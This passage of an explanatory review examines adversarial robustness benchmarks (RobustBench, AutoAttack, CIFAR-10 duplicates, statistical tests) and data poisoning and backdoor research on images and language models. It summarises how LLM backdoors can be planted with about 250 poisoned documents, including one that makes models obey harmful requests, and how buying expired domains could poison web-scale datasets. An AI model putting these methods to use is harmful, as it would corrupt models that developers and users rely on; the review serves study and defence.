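Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the parent collection and retested six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 points, and only two networks swapped places in the ranking. ResNet-110's error rate rose from 5.26% to 5.77%, or about 51 more mistakes on 10,000 images. Since only about 325 images had changed, the network must have misclassified roughly 16% of the replacements, compared with about 5% if they had been no harder than the rest of the test set. The same type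 of network misclassified 14.8% of the images in CIFAR-10.1. So memorised duplicates account for only part of the increase, and both teams seem to have collected harder pictures than Krizhevsky's students did.

Duplicates inflate a robustness figure most when the model withstands the attack on every one of them. In that case, a model with a robust accuracy of 74% would have about 73.2% on the remaining images if there are 286 duplicates, and about 71.7% if there are 800. The duplicates can therefore inflate this figure by at most 0.8 or 2.3 points, depending on which count is right.

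Wrong labels matter even less. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They confirmed 54 errors in CIFAR-10's test set, or 0.54%. A model with 98.4% clean accuracy makes 160 mistakes, so up to a third of them could be correct answers to mislabelled pictures. A model with 74% robust accuracy fails on 2,600 images, so 54 wrong labels make little difference.

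Duplicates can cause more trouble when researchers add training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, as many did before its withdrawal. Unless they first remove copies of CIFAR-10 test images, they train the model on the same pictures they use to test it. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed about 24,000 copies and near-copies before using the collection for training, an average of more than two for every test image.

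### How RobustBench measures robust accuracy

The formula for robust accuracy given earlier took the worst result over the attacks that a researcher had tried. The exact definition takes the worst case over every permitted change:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], where the minimum is over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every value j.

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of N test images, yᵢ is its correct class, and δ is the change to the image. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts only if no permitted change fools the model.

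Calculating this exactly is impractical for networks of a useful size. Attacks give an upper bound, and mathematical proofs give a lower bound that is often far too low. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), therefore chose to rank models by the upper bound and to make it as tight as they could with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order:

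1. A gradient attack that chooses its own step size tries to lower the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
2. The same attack runs again with a different goal. It tries to reduce the gap between the score of the correct class and the best score of any other class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. A model can make the gradient in step 1 almost vanish by inflating all its scores, but this ratio stays the same if every score is multiplied by the same number.
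3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a particular wrong class.
4. The Square Attack uses no gradient. It makes random changes, looks only at the model's output, and keeps the changes that help.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, gives a small example in which a model classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack fools the model on 19 of the 46, and the second fools it on one more, which leaves 26, or 52% of the 50. An ordinary gradient attack from another software library had left 58% on the same images, and the six-point difference comes entirely from the quality of the attack.

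A fixed set of attacks works only on certain kinds of model, so Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if its gradient is not zero almost everywhere, it always gives the same answer to the same image, and it does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Thermometer encoding and random resizing, which Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, would both be rejected. A rejected defence might still be good, but someone has to design an attack by hand to test it.

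AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that meet the conditions. One sign, as with thermometer encoding, is that an attack with less access to the model does better than one with more. This happened when the Square Attack was used against k-winners-take-all, a published defence. The defence had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran the Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. The leaderboard flags such cases and accepts results from adaptive attacks.

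Even so, the standard test corrected many robustness claims. In about late 2020, an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed defences from two leading conferences with almost no robust accuracy: 0.28% for one from ICCV 2019 and 0.26% for one from ICLR 2020, compared with 0% for an ordinary model with no defence.

Robustness figures also depend on the software that runs the attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They scored each one by how close it came, across the whole range of budgets, to the best result all the attacks achieved together. The gradient attack that AutoAttack uses in its first two steps scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They traced such differences to details like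 the number of restarts. A team using the weaker version would probably report a robust accuracy much higher than the true one.

### The best results and what they have in common

In Ecosyste.ms's copy of the documentation, which dates from about August 2025, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It came from a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen by almost eight points in about four years, from 65.87% in late 2020. The best ImageNet model, from a December 2023 preprint, had a robust accuracy of 59.68% at 4/255 and a clean accuracy of 78.62%.

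Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 depended on additional training images. In 2020, one team trained the same large network both ways and reached 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% without them. A year later, a model of the same design reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images from an image generator. The record model from 2024 also learned from synthetic images. The leaderboard's column for extra data apparently covers only real pictures. In the rows reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, models trained on extra photographs have a tick in that column, but models trained on 10 million or 100 million synthetic images have a cross. A high CIFAR-10 figure therefore may not show how well a method would work with only 50,000 training images.

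Some methods appear in both lists, which allows a rough test of whether success on CIFAR-10 predicts success on ImageNet. The table gives the best result for each:

| Method | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Robust accuracy on ImageNet (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.10% | 58.92% |
| Robust Principles | 71.07% | 48.94% |
| MixedNUTS | 69.71% | 58.50% |
| Data filtering | 58.09% | 40.60% |
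| XCiT with a "light recipe" | 57.58% | 47.60% |
| Standard adversarial training (Robustness library) | 49.25% | 29.22% |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.21% | 26.24% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). But the gap between two methods on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to their gap on ImageNet. Robust Principles scores 1.4 points higher than MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10 and almost ten points lower on ImageNet. The comparison is also imprecise because most of the teams used different networks for the two datasets. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS improve or combine models that are already trained, so their results depend on which models were available.

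The figures also apply only to small, deliberate changes to pixel values. In the documentation's results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, but someone choosing a model for an outdoor camera would want to test fog separately.

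### When is a gap between two models real?

A robust accuracy measured on 10,000 images has some random error, because another 10,000 images of the same kind would give a slightly different result. For a true value of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.9 points in each direction. The standard error for the example above, with 50 images and a result of 52%, is about seven points.

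The two best CIFAR-10 models scored 73.71% and 73.10%, a difference of 61 images. If each had been tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.62 points, and a gap of 0.61 would mean very little. But both faced the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both. A paired test uses this by looking only at the images on which the models disagree. If b is the number that only the better model gets right, and c the number that only the other gets right, then

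z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the models disagree on 401 images, with b = 231 and c = 170. Then z is 3.0 and the gap is probably real. If they disagree on 1,601 images, with b = 831 and c = 770, z is only 1.5. Both cases give the same gap of 61 images, so the leaderboard percentages alone cannot settle the matter. Researchers can download many of the models and count the disagreements themselves.

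Gaps between models on ImageNet need even more caution. The example command in RobustBench's documentation uses 5,000 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points when accuracy is near 60%. The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 points, or six images.

These calculations account only for random variation between samples of the same kind of image, not for changes in how people select the images. Such a change lowered the models' accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 3 to 15 points.

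### What 8/255 means on a larger image

A budget of 8/255 limits the change to each value, but not the total change. One way to measure the total is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes each of d values by the full ε, the length is ε × √d. Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224×224 pixels, which gives:

| Image | Number of values | Change to each value | Euclidean length |
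|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32×3 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

With the same limit per value, an attacker can make a change seven times as long on the larger image. RobustBench halves the limit for ImageNet, which still allows a change 3.5 times as long as on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet test is therefore milder than its CIFAR-10 test when measured by the limit per value, but harsher when measured by the length of the change. An ImageNet limit of about 1.1/255 would allow the same length as on CIFAR-10.

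Some researchers instead limit the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) allows a sum of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is five times as large but covers 49 times as many values, so the average change allowed per value is only about a tenth as large. Attacks under this kind of limit usually make large changes to a few values. When Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to each value at 32/255, and often much lower, attacks on ordinary models typically kept 97% of their success by spreading smaller changes over more values. Two attacks with the same limit on the sum can therefore produce images that look very different.

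### Are larger images easier to attack?

Theory gives a reason to expect so. Let L be the model's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and let gⱼ be the gradient for value j, which shows how fast L rises when that value changes. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ.

The attacker raises the loss most by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction increases it, which adds ε × Σⱼ|gⱼ|. If the Euclidean length of the gradient stays about the same as images get larger, each |gⱼ| shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, so the sum of all d terms grows like d × 1/√d = √d. Going from 3,072 to 150,528 values would therefore let the attacker add about seven times as much to the loss with the same ε, or add the same amount with about a seventh of the change per value.

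*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) proves that the sum grows this way for many standard network designs. The proof applies to networks before training, with random weights of the usual scale, and assumes that the change is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect. In the paper's experiments, the growth persisted after training, though methods that keep the gradient small weakened it.

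Despite this result, a classifier for large images need not be easier to fool. For example, a program could shrink a 224×224 photograph to 32×32 by averaging blocks of 49 pixels, then pass it to a robust CIFAR-10 model. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255, each average also changes by at most 8/255, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels. In this program the gradient gets shorter as the photograph gets larger, so the assumption behind the √d rule fails. However, shrinking the photograph discards the detail that makes larger photographs useful.

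Measurements on faces fit the rule remarkably well. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained networks to recognise four hair colours in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, after shrinking the pictures to three sizes. The networks had no defence. AutoAttack fooled them on the following shares of images:

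| Image size | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 10.9% | 27.7% | 68.3% | 99.4% |
| 64×64 | 28.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 128×128 | 62.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the width doubles √d, so the rule predicts that half the budget will do the same damage. The figures fit this, with 27.7% at 1/255 on the smallest images and 28.1% at 0.5/255 on the next size. The next diagonal of the table gives 68.3%, 69.9% and 62.0%. These results cover one task and one kind of network, and adversarially trained networks may behave differently. But they are a strong reason not to assume that an undefended model that resists a change of 0.5/255 on small images will also resist it on large ones.

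### Is the standard attack too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues collected these figures for a different argument. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because its changes are so large that a simple detector can catch them, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, from broad to fine. A random forest, a standard classifier, then learns to tell ordinary images from attacked ones by the strength of each pattern.

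The table shows the results for the version of the detector that is given only the image. Lorenz and colleagues report how many attacked images got past the detector, which gives the detection rates directly. The false alarms in the last column are calculated from their F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, assuming the tests used equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images.

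| Dataset and image size | AutoAttack images caught | Carlini–Wagner images caught | Ordinary images wrongly flagged in the AutoAttack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 100% | 57% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 89% | 52% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 128×128 | 99% | 59% | 33% |
| CelebA-HQ, 32×32 | 78% | 48% | 33% |
| CelebA-HQ, 64×64 | 94% | 53% | 29% |
| CelebA-HQ, 128×128 | 100% | 51% | 15% |

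AutoAttack becomes easier to detect as images get larger, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, does not. The detector catches only about half of the Carlini–Wagner images at every size, which is no better than chance, although the attack fools the undefended network every time. A CIFAR-10 ranking based on AutoAttack is therefore a poor guide to which attack would get past a detector on larger images.

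The false alarms on a third or more of ordinary ImageNet pictures weaken the practical side of the argument. However, Lorenz and colleagues also tested a version of the detector that uses the network's internal calculations as well as the image. On ImageNet, it caught more than 99% of AutoAttack's images at all three sizes, with a false alarm rate of about 3% or less.

An attacker who worries about detection can also use a smaller budget. On 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack at 1/255 still fooled the undefended network almost every time. The detector that uses only the image missed 55% of the attack's images, while the one that uses the network's calculations missed about 6%. At 0.5/255, the second detector missed 24%, and the attack still succeeded on 98% of images. High detection rates at 8/255 are therefore partly due to a budget far larger than the attack needs against an undefended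 network.

The larger problem is that none of these attacks tried to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker would target the detector too, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten earlier detectors. The detection rates of Lorenz and colleagues apply to an attacker who does not know the detector exists. They may be relevant to attacks with ready-made software on a commercial vision service, but they are not evidence of security against a more determined attacker.

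Detection also has no bearing on whether any permitted change fools the model, which is what RobustBench is meant to measure. The networks that Lorenz and colleagues attacked had no defence and would all have scored close to 0% on the leaderboard, so the experiments cannot show whether the ranking of defended models changes on larger images. The methods that appear in both of RobustBench's lists are better evidence, and they suggest that the ranking stays mostly the same.

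## Do poisoning and backdoor results hold for larger training sets?

An evasion attack targets a finished model, so the main doubt about CIFAR-10 results was whether they hold for larger images. The success of a poisoning attack can also depend on the number of training images, the number of classes, and how the victim trains the model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, has about 1.28 million, and the largest public image collections have billions. Several attacks that did well on CIFAR-10 fail after ordinary changes to the training setup. But a larger training set does not reliably protect a model, and for some attacks on very large datasets, the attacker needs to poison only a tiny share of the data.

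### Why poisoning rates do not compare across datasets

Researchers usually describe a poisoning attacker's strength by the poisoning rate. A clean-label backdoor attack normally alters only images of the target class, so the size of that class limits the rate:

| Dataset | Training images | Images in one class | One class as a share of the data | Images at a 1% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
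| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 500 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | about 1,300 | 0.1% | 12,800 |

To poison 1% of the training set, a clean-label attacker must alter a tenth of the target class on CIFAR-10 and the whole class on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, the whole class makes up only about 0.1% of the training set. When Abad and colleagues tested a clean-label attack called Narcissus, they therefore could not poison 0.5% of ImageNet-1K, the lowest rate they used for other attacks.

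In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes labels and can take images from any class, so this limit doesn't apply. But the same poisoning rate still produces different shares of false images in the target class on different datasets. Suppose an attacker relabels 1% of the training images, all from other classes, as the target class. On CIFAR-10, this adds 500 false images to 5,000 real ones, so 9% of the class is false. On ImageNet-1K, it adds 12,800 false images to 1,300 real ones, so 91% is false. The class would be almost 11 times its normal size, and anyone who counted the images per class would notice.

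A recent clean-label backdoor attack gives a worked example. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, tested it on several datasets, including a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 129,395 training images:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100-class ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 20 | 50 | 520 |
| Share of the training data | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Share of the target class | 0.4% | 10% | 40% |
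| Largest change to each value | 10/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 95.72% | 96.39% | 83.76% |

The attack on the ImageNet subset used ten times the poisoning rate of the attack on CIFAR-10, and it altered 26 times as many images and 100 times the share of the target class. It also changed each image more, but succeeded less often. Altering 520 images of one class in the full ImageNet-1K would give a poisoning rate of 0.04%, the same as on CIFAR-10, but those images would still make up 40% of the class. Yang and colleagues did not test the full dataset.

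The share of a class that an attacker must supply determines who could carry out the attack. A single user of a photo site could supply 20 pictures, but supplying 40% of a class is much harder if the pictures come from many places. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. Depending on the class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. Even for "dog", the most concentrated class, the five largest sources together supplied only 36.

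The attack was also more sensitive to the number of poisoned images on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues reduced that number from 520 to 460 on the ImageNet subset, the ASR fell from 84% to 59%. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image still gave an ASR of 74%. An attacker can partly compensate by strengthening the trigger at test time. With a trigger 1.5 times as strong, the ASR on the ImageNet subset rose to 98%.

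The earlier attacks in the same comparison also ranked differently on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, GenBound had an ASR of 10% and COMBAT had 6%. On the ImageNet subset, COMBAT reached 58% and GenBound only 1%. Choosing between them by their CIFAR-10 results would have meant picking the weaker attack for larger images, at least with these numbers of poisoned images.

### What happened to published attacks when the setup changed

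Schwarzschild and colleagues took four published attacks, reproduced each in roughly its original CIFAR-10 setup, and then changed one part of the setup at a time. Two of the attacks use no trigger and try to make the model misclassify one particular image:

- Feature collision alters training images so that the network's internal description of them closely resembles its description of the target image.
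- Convex polytope uses several altered images whose descriptions surround that of the target.

The other two, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor, use a small patch as the trigger. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with a standard error of up to about five percentage points.

| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
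|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (as in the original) | 80% | 18% |
| Changes of at most 8/255 to poisoned images | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Victim starts from a model trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (as in the original) | 2% |

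"Standard training" here means rescaling the pixel values, using data augmentation, and training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for image classifiers. The developers of the first two attacks had tested them only on models trained with another method, Adam. Most of the drop for these two attacks came from rescaling and augmentation, since with both in place they also fell to 42% and 37% under Adam. For convex polytope under SGD, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of the 12% in its detailed results, but both are far below 88%.

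None of these changes is a defence, but a company that trained an ordinary ResNet-18 in the usual way would have stopped most of these attacks without knowing they existed. The original results showed that poisoning was possible, but they were a poor guide to how often it would succeed against a typical victim.

The attacks that target one image also depended on that exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target photograph left to right, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car cannot know exactly which photograph the camera will take.

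Backdoor success depended heavily on the size and design of the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with an 8×8-pixel patch, but only 20% with a 3×3 patch. An 8×8 patch covers about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.1% of a 224×224 image, so readers can infer little from the patch size in pixels alone about how the attack would do on larger images. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger backdoor's patch.

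Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested whether the poisoning rate is a fair measure of the attacker's strength. They kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images, with five poisoned, to all 50,000, with 500 poisoned:

| Attack | 500 training images | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 76% | 26% |
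| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

Convex polytope looks perfect and the clean-label backdoor almost useless when they are tested with 500 training images. With 50,000 images and the same poisoning rate, the clean-label backdoor is the most effective of the four attacks and convex polytope the least.

They also set up a common benchmark with standard training and a limit of 8/255, and ran it on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 500 training images, each 64×64 pixels. When the victim trained a network from scratch, the larger images did not make the attacks weaker overall. Bullseye Polytope, a later version of convex polytope, succeeded 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 44% on TinyImageNet. Witches' Brew, another attack on single images, succeeded 26% and 32% of the time. Feature collision, convex polytope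 and both backdoors stayed at 4% or less on both datasets.

This comparison is imperfect because the attacker could alter half of a class on TinyImageNet (250 images) but only a tenth of one on CIFAR-10 (500 images). The networks also differed, and each TinyImageNet result comes from only 25 trials, with a standard error of up to ten percentage points. Still, the gap for Bullseye Polytope is too large for chance to explain, so an attack's failure on CIFAR-10 is not good evidence that it will fail elsewhere.

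All these attacks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones can work against standard training. Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded with 20 poisoned images against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Its ASR depended on the type of network. With the same 20 images, it was 99% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but 36% on a small vision transformer, a newer design that generally needs more training data. With 100 poisoned images, the ASR on the transformer rose to 54%.

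### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

A larger training set makes a poisoning attack harder if the attack requires a fixed share of the data, but easier if it requires a fixed number of examples, because the attacker has more places to insert them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents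 made up 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. An attacker could plausibly write 250 documents and put them online, but 155,000 would take a much larger operation.

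They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They also found it with a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests when the trigger is present, which they added during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. For the German backdoor, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

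Souly and colleagues tested no image models, and the evidence on images is mixed. Two sets of results from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark make it possible to hold the number of poisoned images constant and add clean ones. In both, the victim starts from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains only its last layer on CIFAR-10 images. The results for feature collision are:

| Poisoned images | Success with 2,500 training images | Success with a larger training set | Size of the larger set |
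|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 59% | 23% | 10,000 |
| 250 | 93% | 14% | 25,000 |

The additional clean images made the attack much weaker even though the number of poisoned images in each row stayed the same, so that number alone does not determine the success rate. Convex polytope shows the same pattern. The bottom row is an extreme case because 250 poisoned images are an entire class in the smaller set. The two backdoors almost always failed in this benchmark, so their results cannot show whether the same is true of backdoors.

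Yang and colleagues' results better fit the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images. Twenty poisoned images gave an ASR of 96% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CelebA-8, a task built from three CelebA attributes, although CelebA-8 has more than three times as many training images. The ImageNet subset has fewer training images than CelebA-8 but needed 26 times as many poisoned ones, so training set size alone cannot explain why it was harder to poison. Yang and colleagues point to its larger and more richly textured pictures.

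The evidence may be mixed because clean data weakens some attacks more than others. Feature collision has to make the model misclassify an ordinary photograph, and every additional clean picture of the same kind of object helps the model learn the right answer. A backdoor trigger, such as an odd phrase or an artificial pattern, rarely appears in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to weaken the backdoor. Testing this on images would require adding only clean pictures while keeping the task, trigger and number of poisoned images the same. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to assume that 250 poisoned pictures are enough for an image dataset of any size.

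### Can an attacker get into a large image dataset?

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can alter some of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether this is realistic. Many large image datasets are too big, or too legally risky, to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can replace the pictures that later users download.

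An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domain names for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domain names had expired. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.6% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of about 100,000 celebrity photographs. CIFAR-10 and CelebA come as finished files, so an attacker cannot poison them this way.

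Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset of about three million images, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. They told the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied about the problem, and six of the datasets now follow their advice to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. A user's software can then reject replaced pictures, but it also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or saved again.

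They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) that an attacker could have bought control of, but only in their own copy of LAION-400M. They left the captions unchanged and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong class 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a filter for sexual content flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

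This is direct evidence that a very low poisoning rate can be enough for an image dataset thousands of times larger than CIFAR-10. The rate was 160 times lower than in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, though the attack used 50 times as many poisoned images. The comparison is limited because Carlini and colleagues targeted individual pictures and planted no trigger. They also used only one dataset size in this test, so it can't show whether 1,000 poisoned images would be enough for a dataset ten times as large.

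### Do backdoor defences work on larger datasets?

Research on defences has relied on small datasets at least as much as research on attacks has. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading security and AI conferences. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. The earlier figure, that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, comes from their introduction. In their conclusion they write that 73% of the defences were tested only on these two. That is less likely, since they also report that most papers used three datasets.

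The attacks in these papers were often old and easy to see. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. BadNets stamps a patch on the image, and Blended lays a faint second picture over it. Both are dirty-label attacks, and few papers tested a clean-label attack. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

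Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. These covered 15 defences, five attacks, four types of network and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They did not include CIFAR-10, so the results do not directly show whether CIFAR-10 findings hold on larger datasets. CIFAR-100 is the closest substitute, though it has ten times as many classes.

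Some of the attacks did not carry over even without a defence. The ranges below cover the four types of network:

| Attack | ASR on MNIST | ASR on CIFAR-100 | ASR on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | about 100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| Blended | 100% | 37–99% | 85–91% |
| AdvDoor | 3–6% | 96–100% | below 0.1% |
| Narcissus | below 0.2% | 47–84% | 0.2–2% |

Narcissus failed on ImageNet-1K, which fits the limit on clean-label attacks, since a whole class is only 0.1% of the data. This limit cannot explain why AdvDoor failed, because AdvDoor is a dirty-label attack. Both attacks also failed on MNIST, so they do not simply get harder as the dataset grows.

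The next table shows how well some of the defences worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. The last column gives clean accuracy when Abad and colleagues applied the defence to an unpoisoned model. Without a defence, such models average about 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy, no attack |
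|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 23% | 12% | 0.2% | 71% | 71% |
| NAD | 33% | 65% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 37% | 65% | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |
| I-BAU | 25% | 40% | 0.9% | 2% | 1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18% | 55% | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| BadExpert | 74% | 82% | 57% | 77% | 79% |

Metasift, which searches the training data for a clean subset, was the only defence that kept the attack success rate low and the accuracy high on ImageNet-1K, and it did so with all four types of network. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced clean accuracy to 12%, too low for the model to be useful. A researcher who had tested the defences only on CIFAR-100 would have rejected Metasift and might have chosen NAD or PDB.

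The last column shows that NAD left accuracy at 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which is what random guessing gives with 1,000 classes. This happened even without an attack, so the defence, rather than the backdoor, had ruined the model, probably because its settings did not suit so large a dataset. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each developer's code and acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. Better settings might make some of them work, but developers mostly found their settings by trial and error and gave no clear method for choosing them in a new situation.

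The evidence for Metasift is also narrow. Its ImageNet-1K results cover only dirty-label attacks, because Narcissus did not work on that dataset. Even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, means about 6,400 altered images, 12 times as many as Yang and colleagues needed on their ImageNet subset. The experiments therefore don't show whether Metasift would find a few hundred clean-label poisoned images.

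Chance also affects these figures. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy hardly changed between runs for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of them, so a single run can make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. Researchers should choose datasets of differing difficulty, several types of network, and both old and recent attacks, since variety matters more than the number of tests. They should tune and check a defence on several datasets, and test it against simple attacks, adaptive attacks, and attacks hidden in different ways, for example in the pixels or in the model's internal calculations. Papers should come with code and report the running time, the effect on a model without a backdoor, and the variation between repeated runs.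 Abad and colleagues also want more work on defences that act before or during training, because about 60% of those they reviewed act only after training. Finally, they recommend combining general defences with ones built for a specific use, and agreeing on a standard way of testing.

Few teams could follow all this advice for every new defence. The successful experiments alone took more than 170 days of computing time, and they covered 15 of the 183 defences. Some ImageNet-1K runs needed over 300 GB of memory and failed. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of verified baseline results, so that a team testing a new defence would not have to rerun all the earlier defences.

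## What do privacy attacks on these datasets show about leaks from real models?

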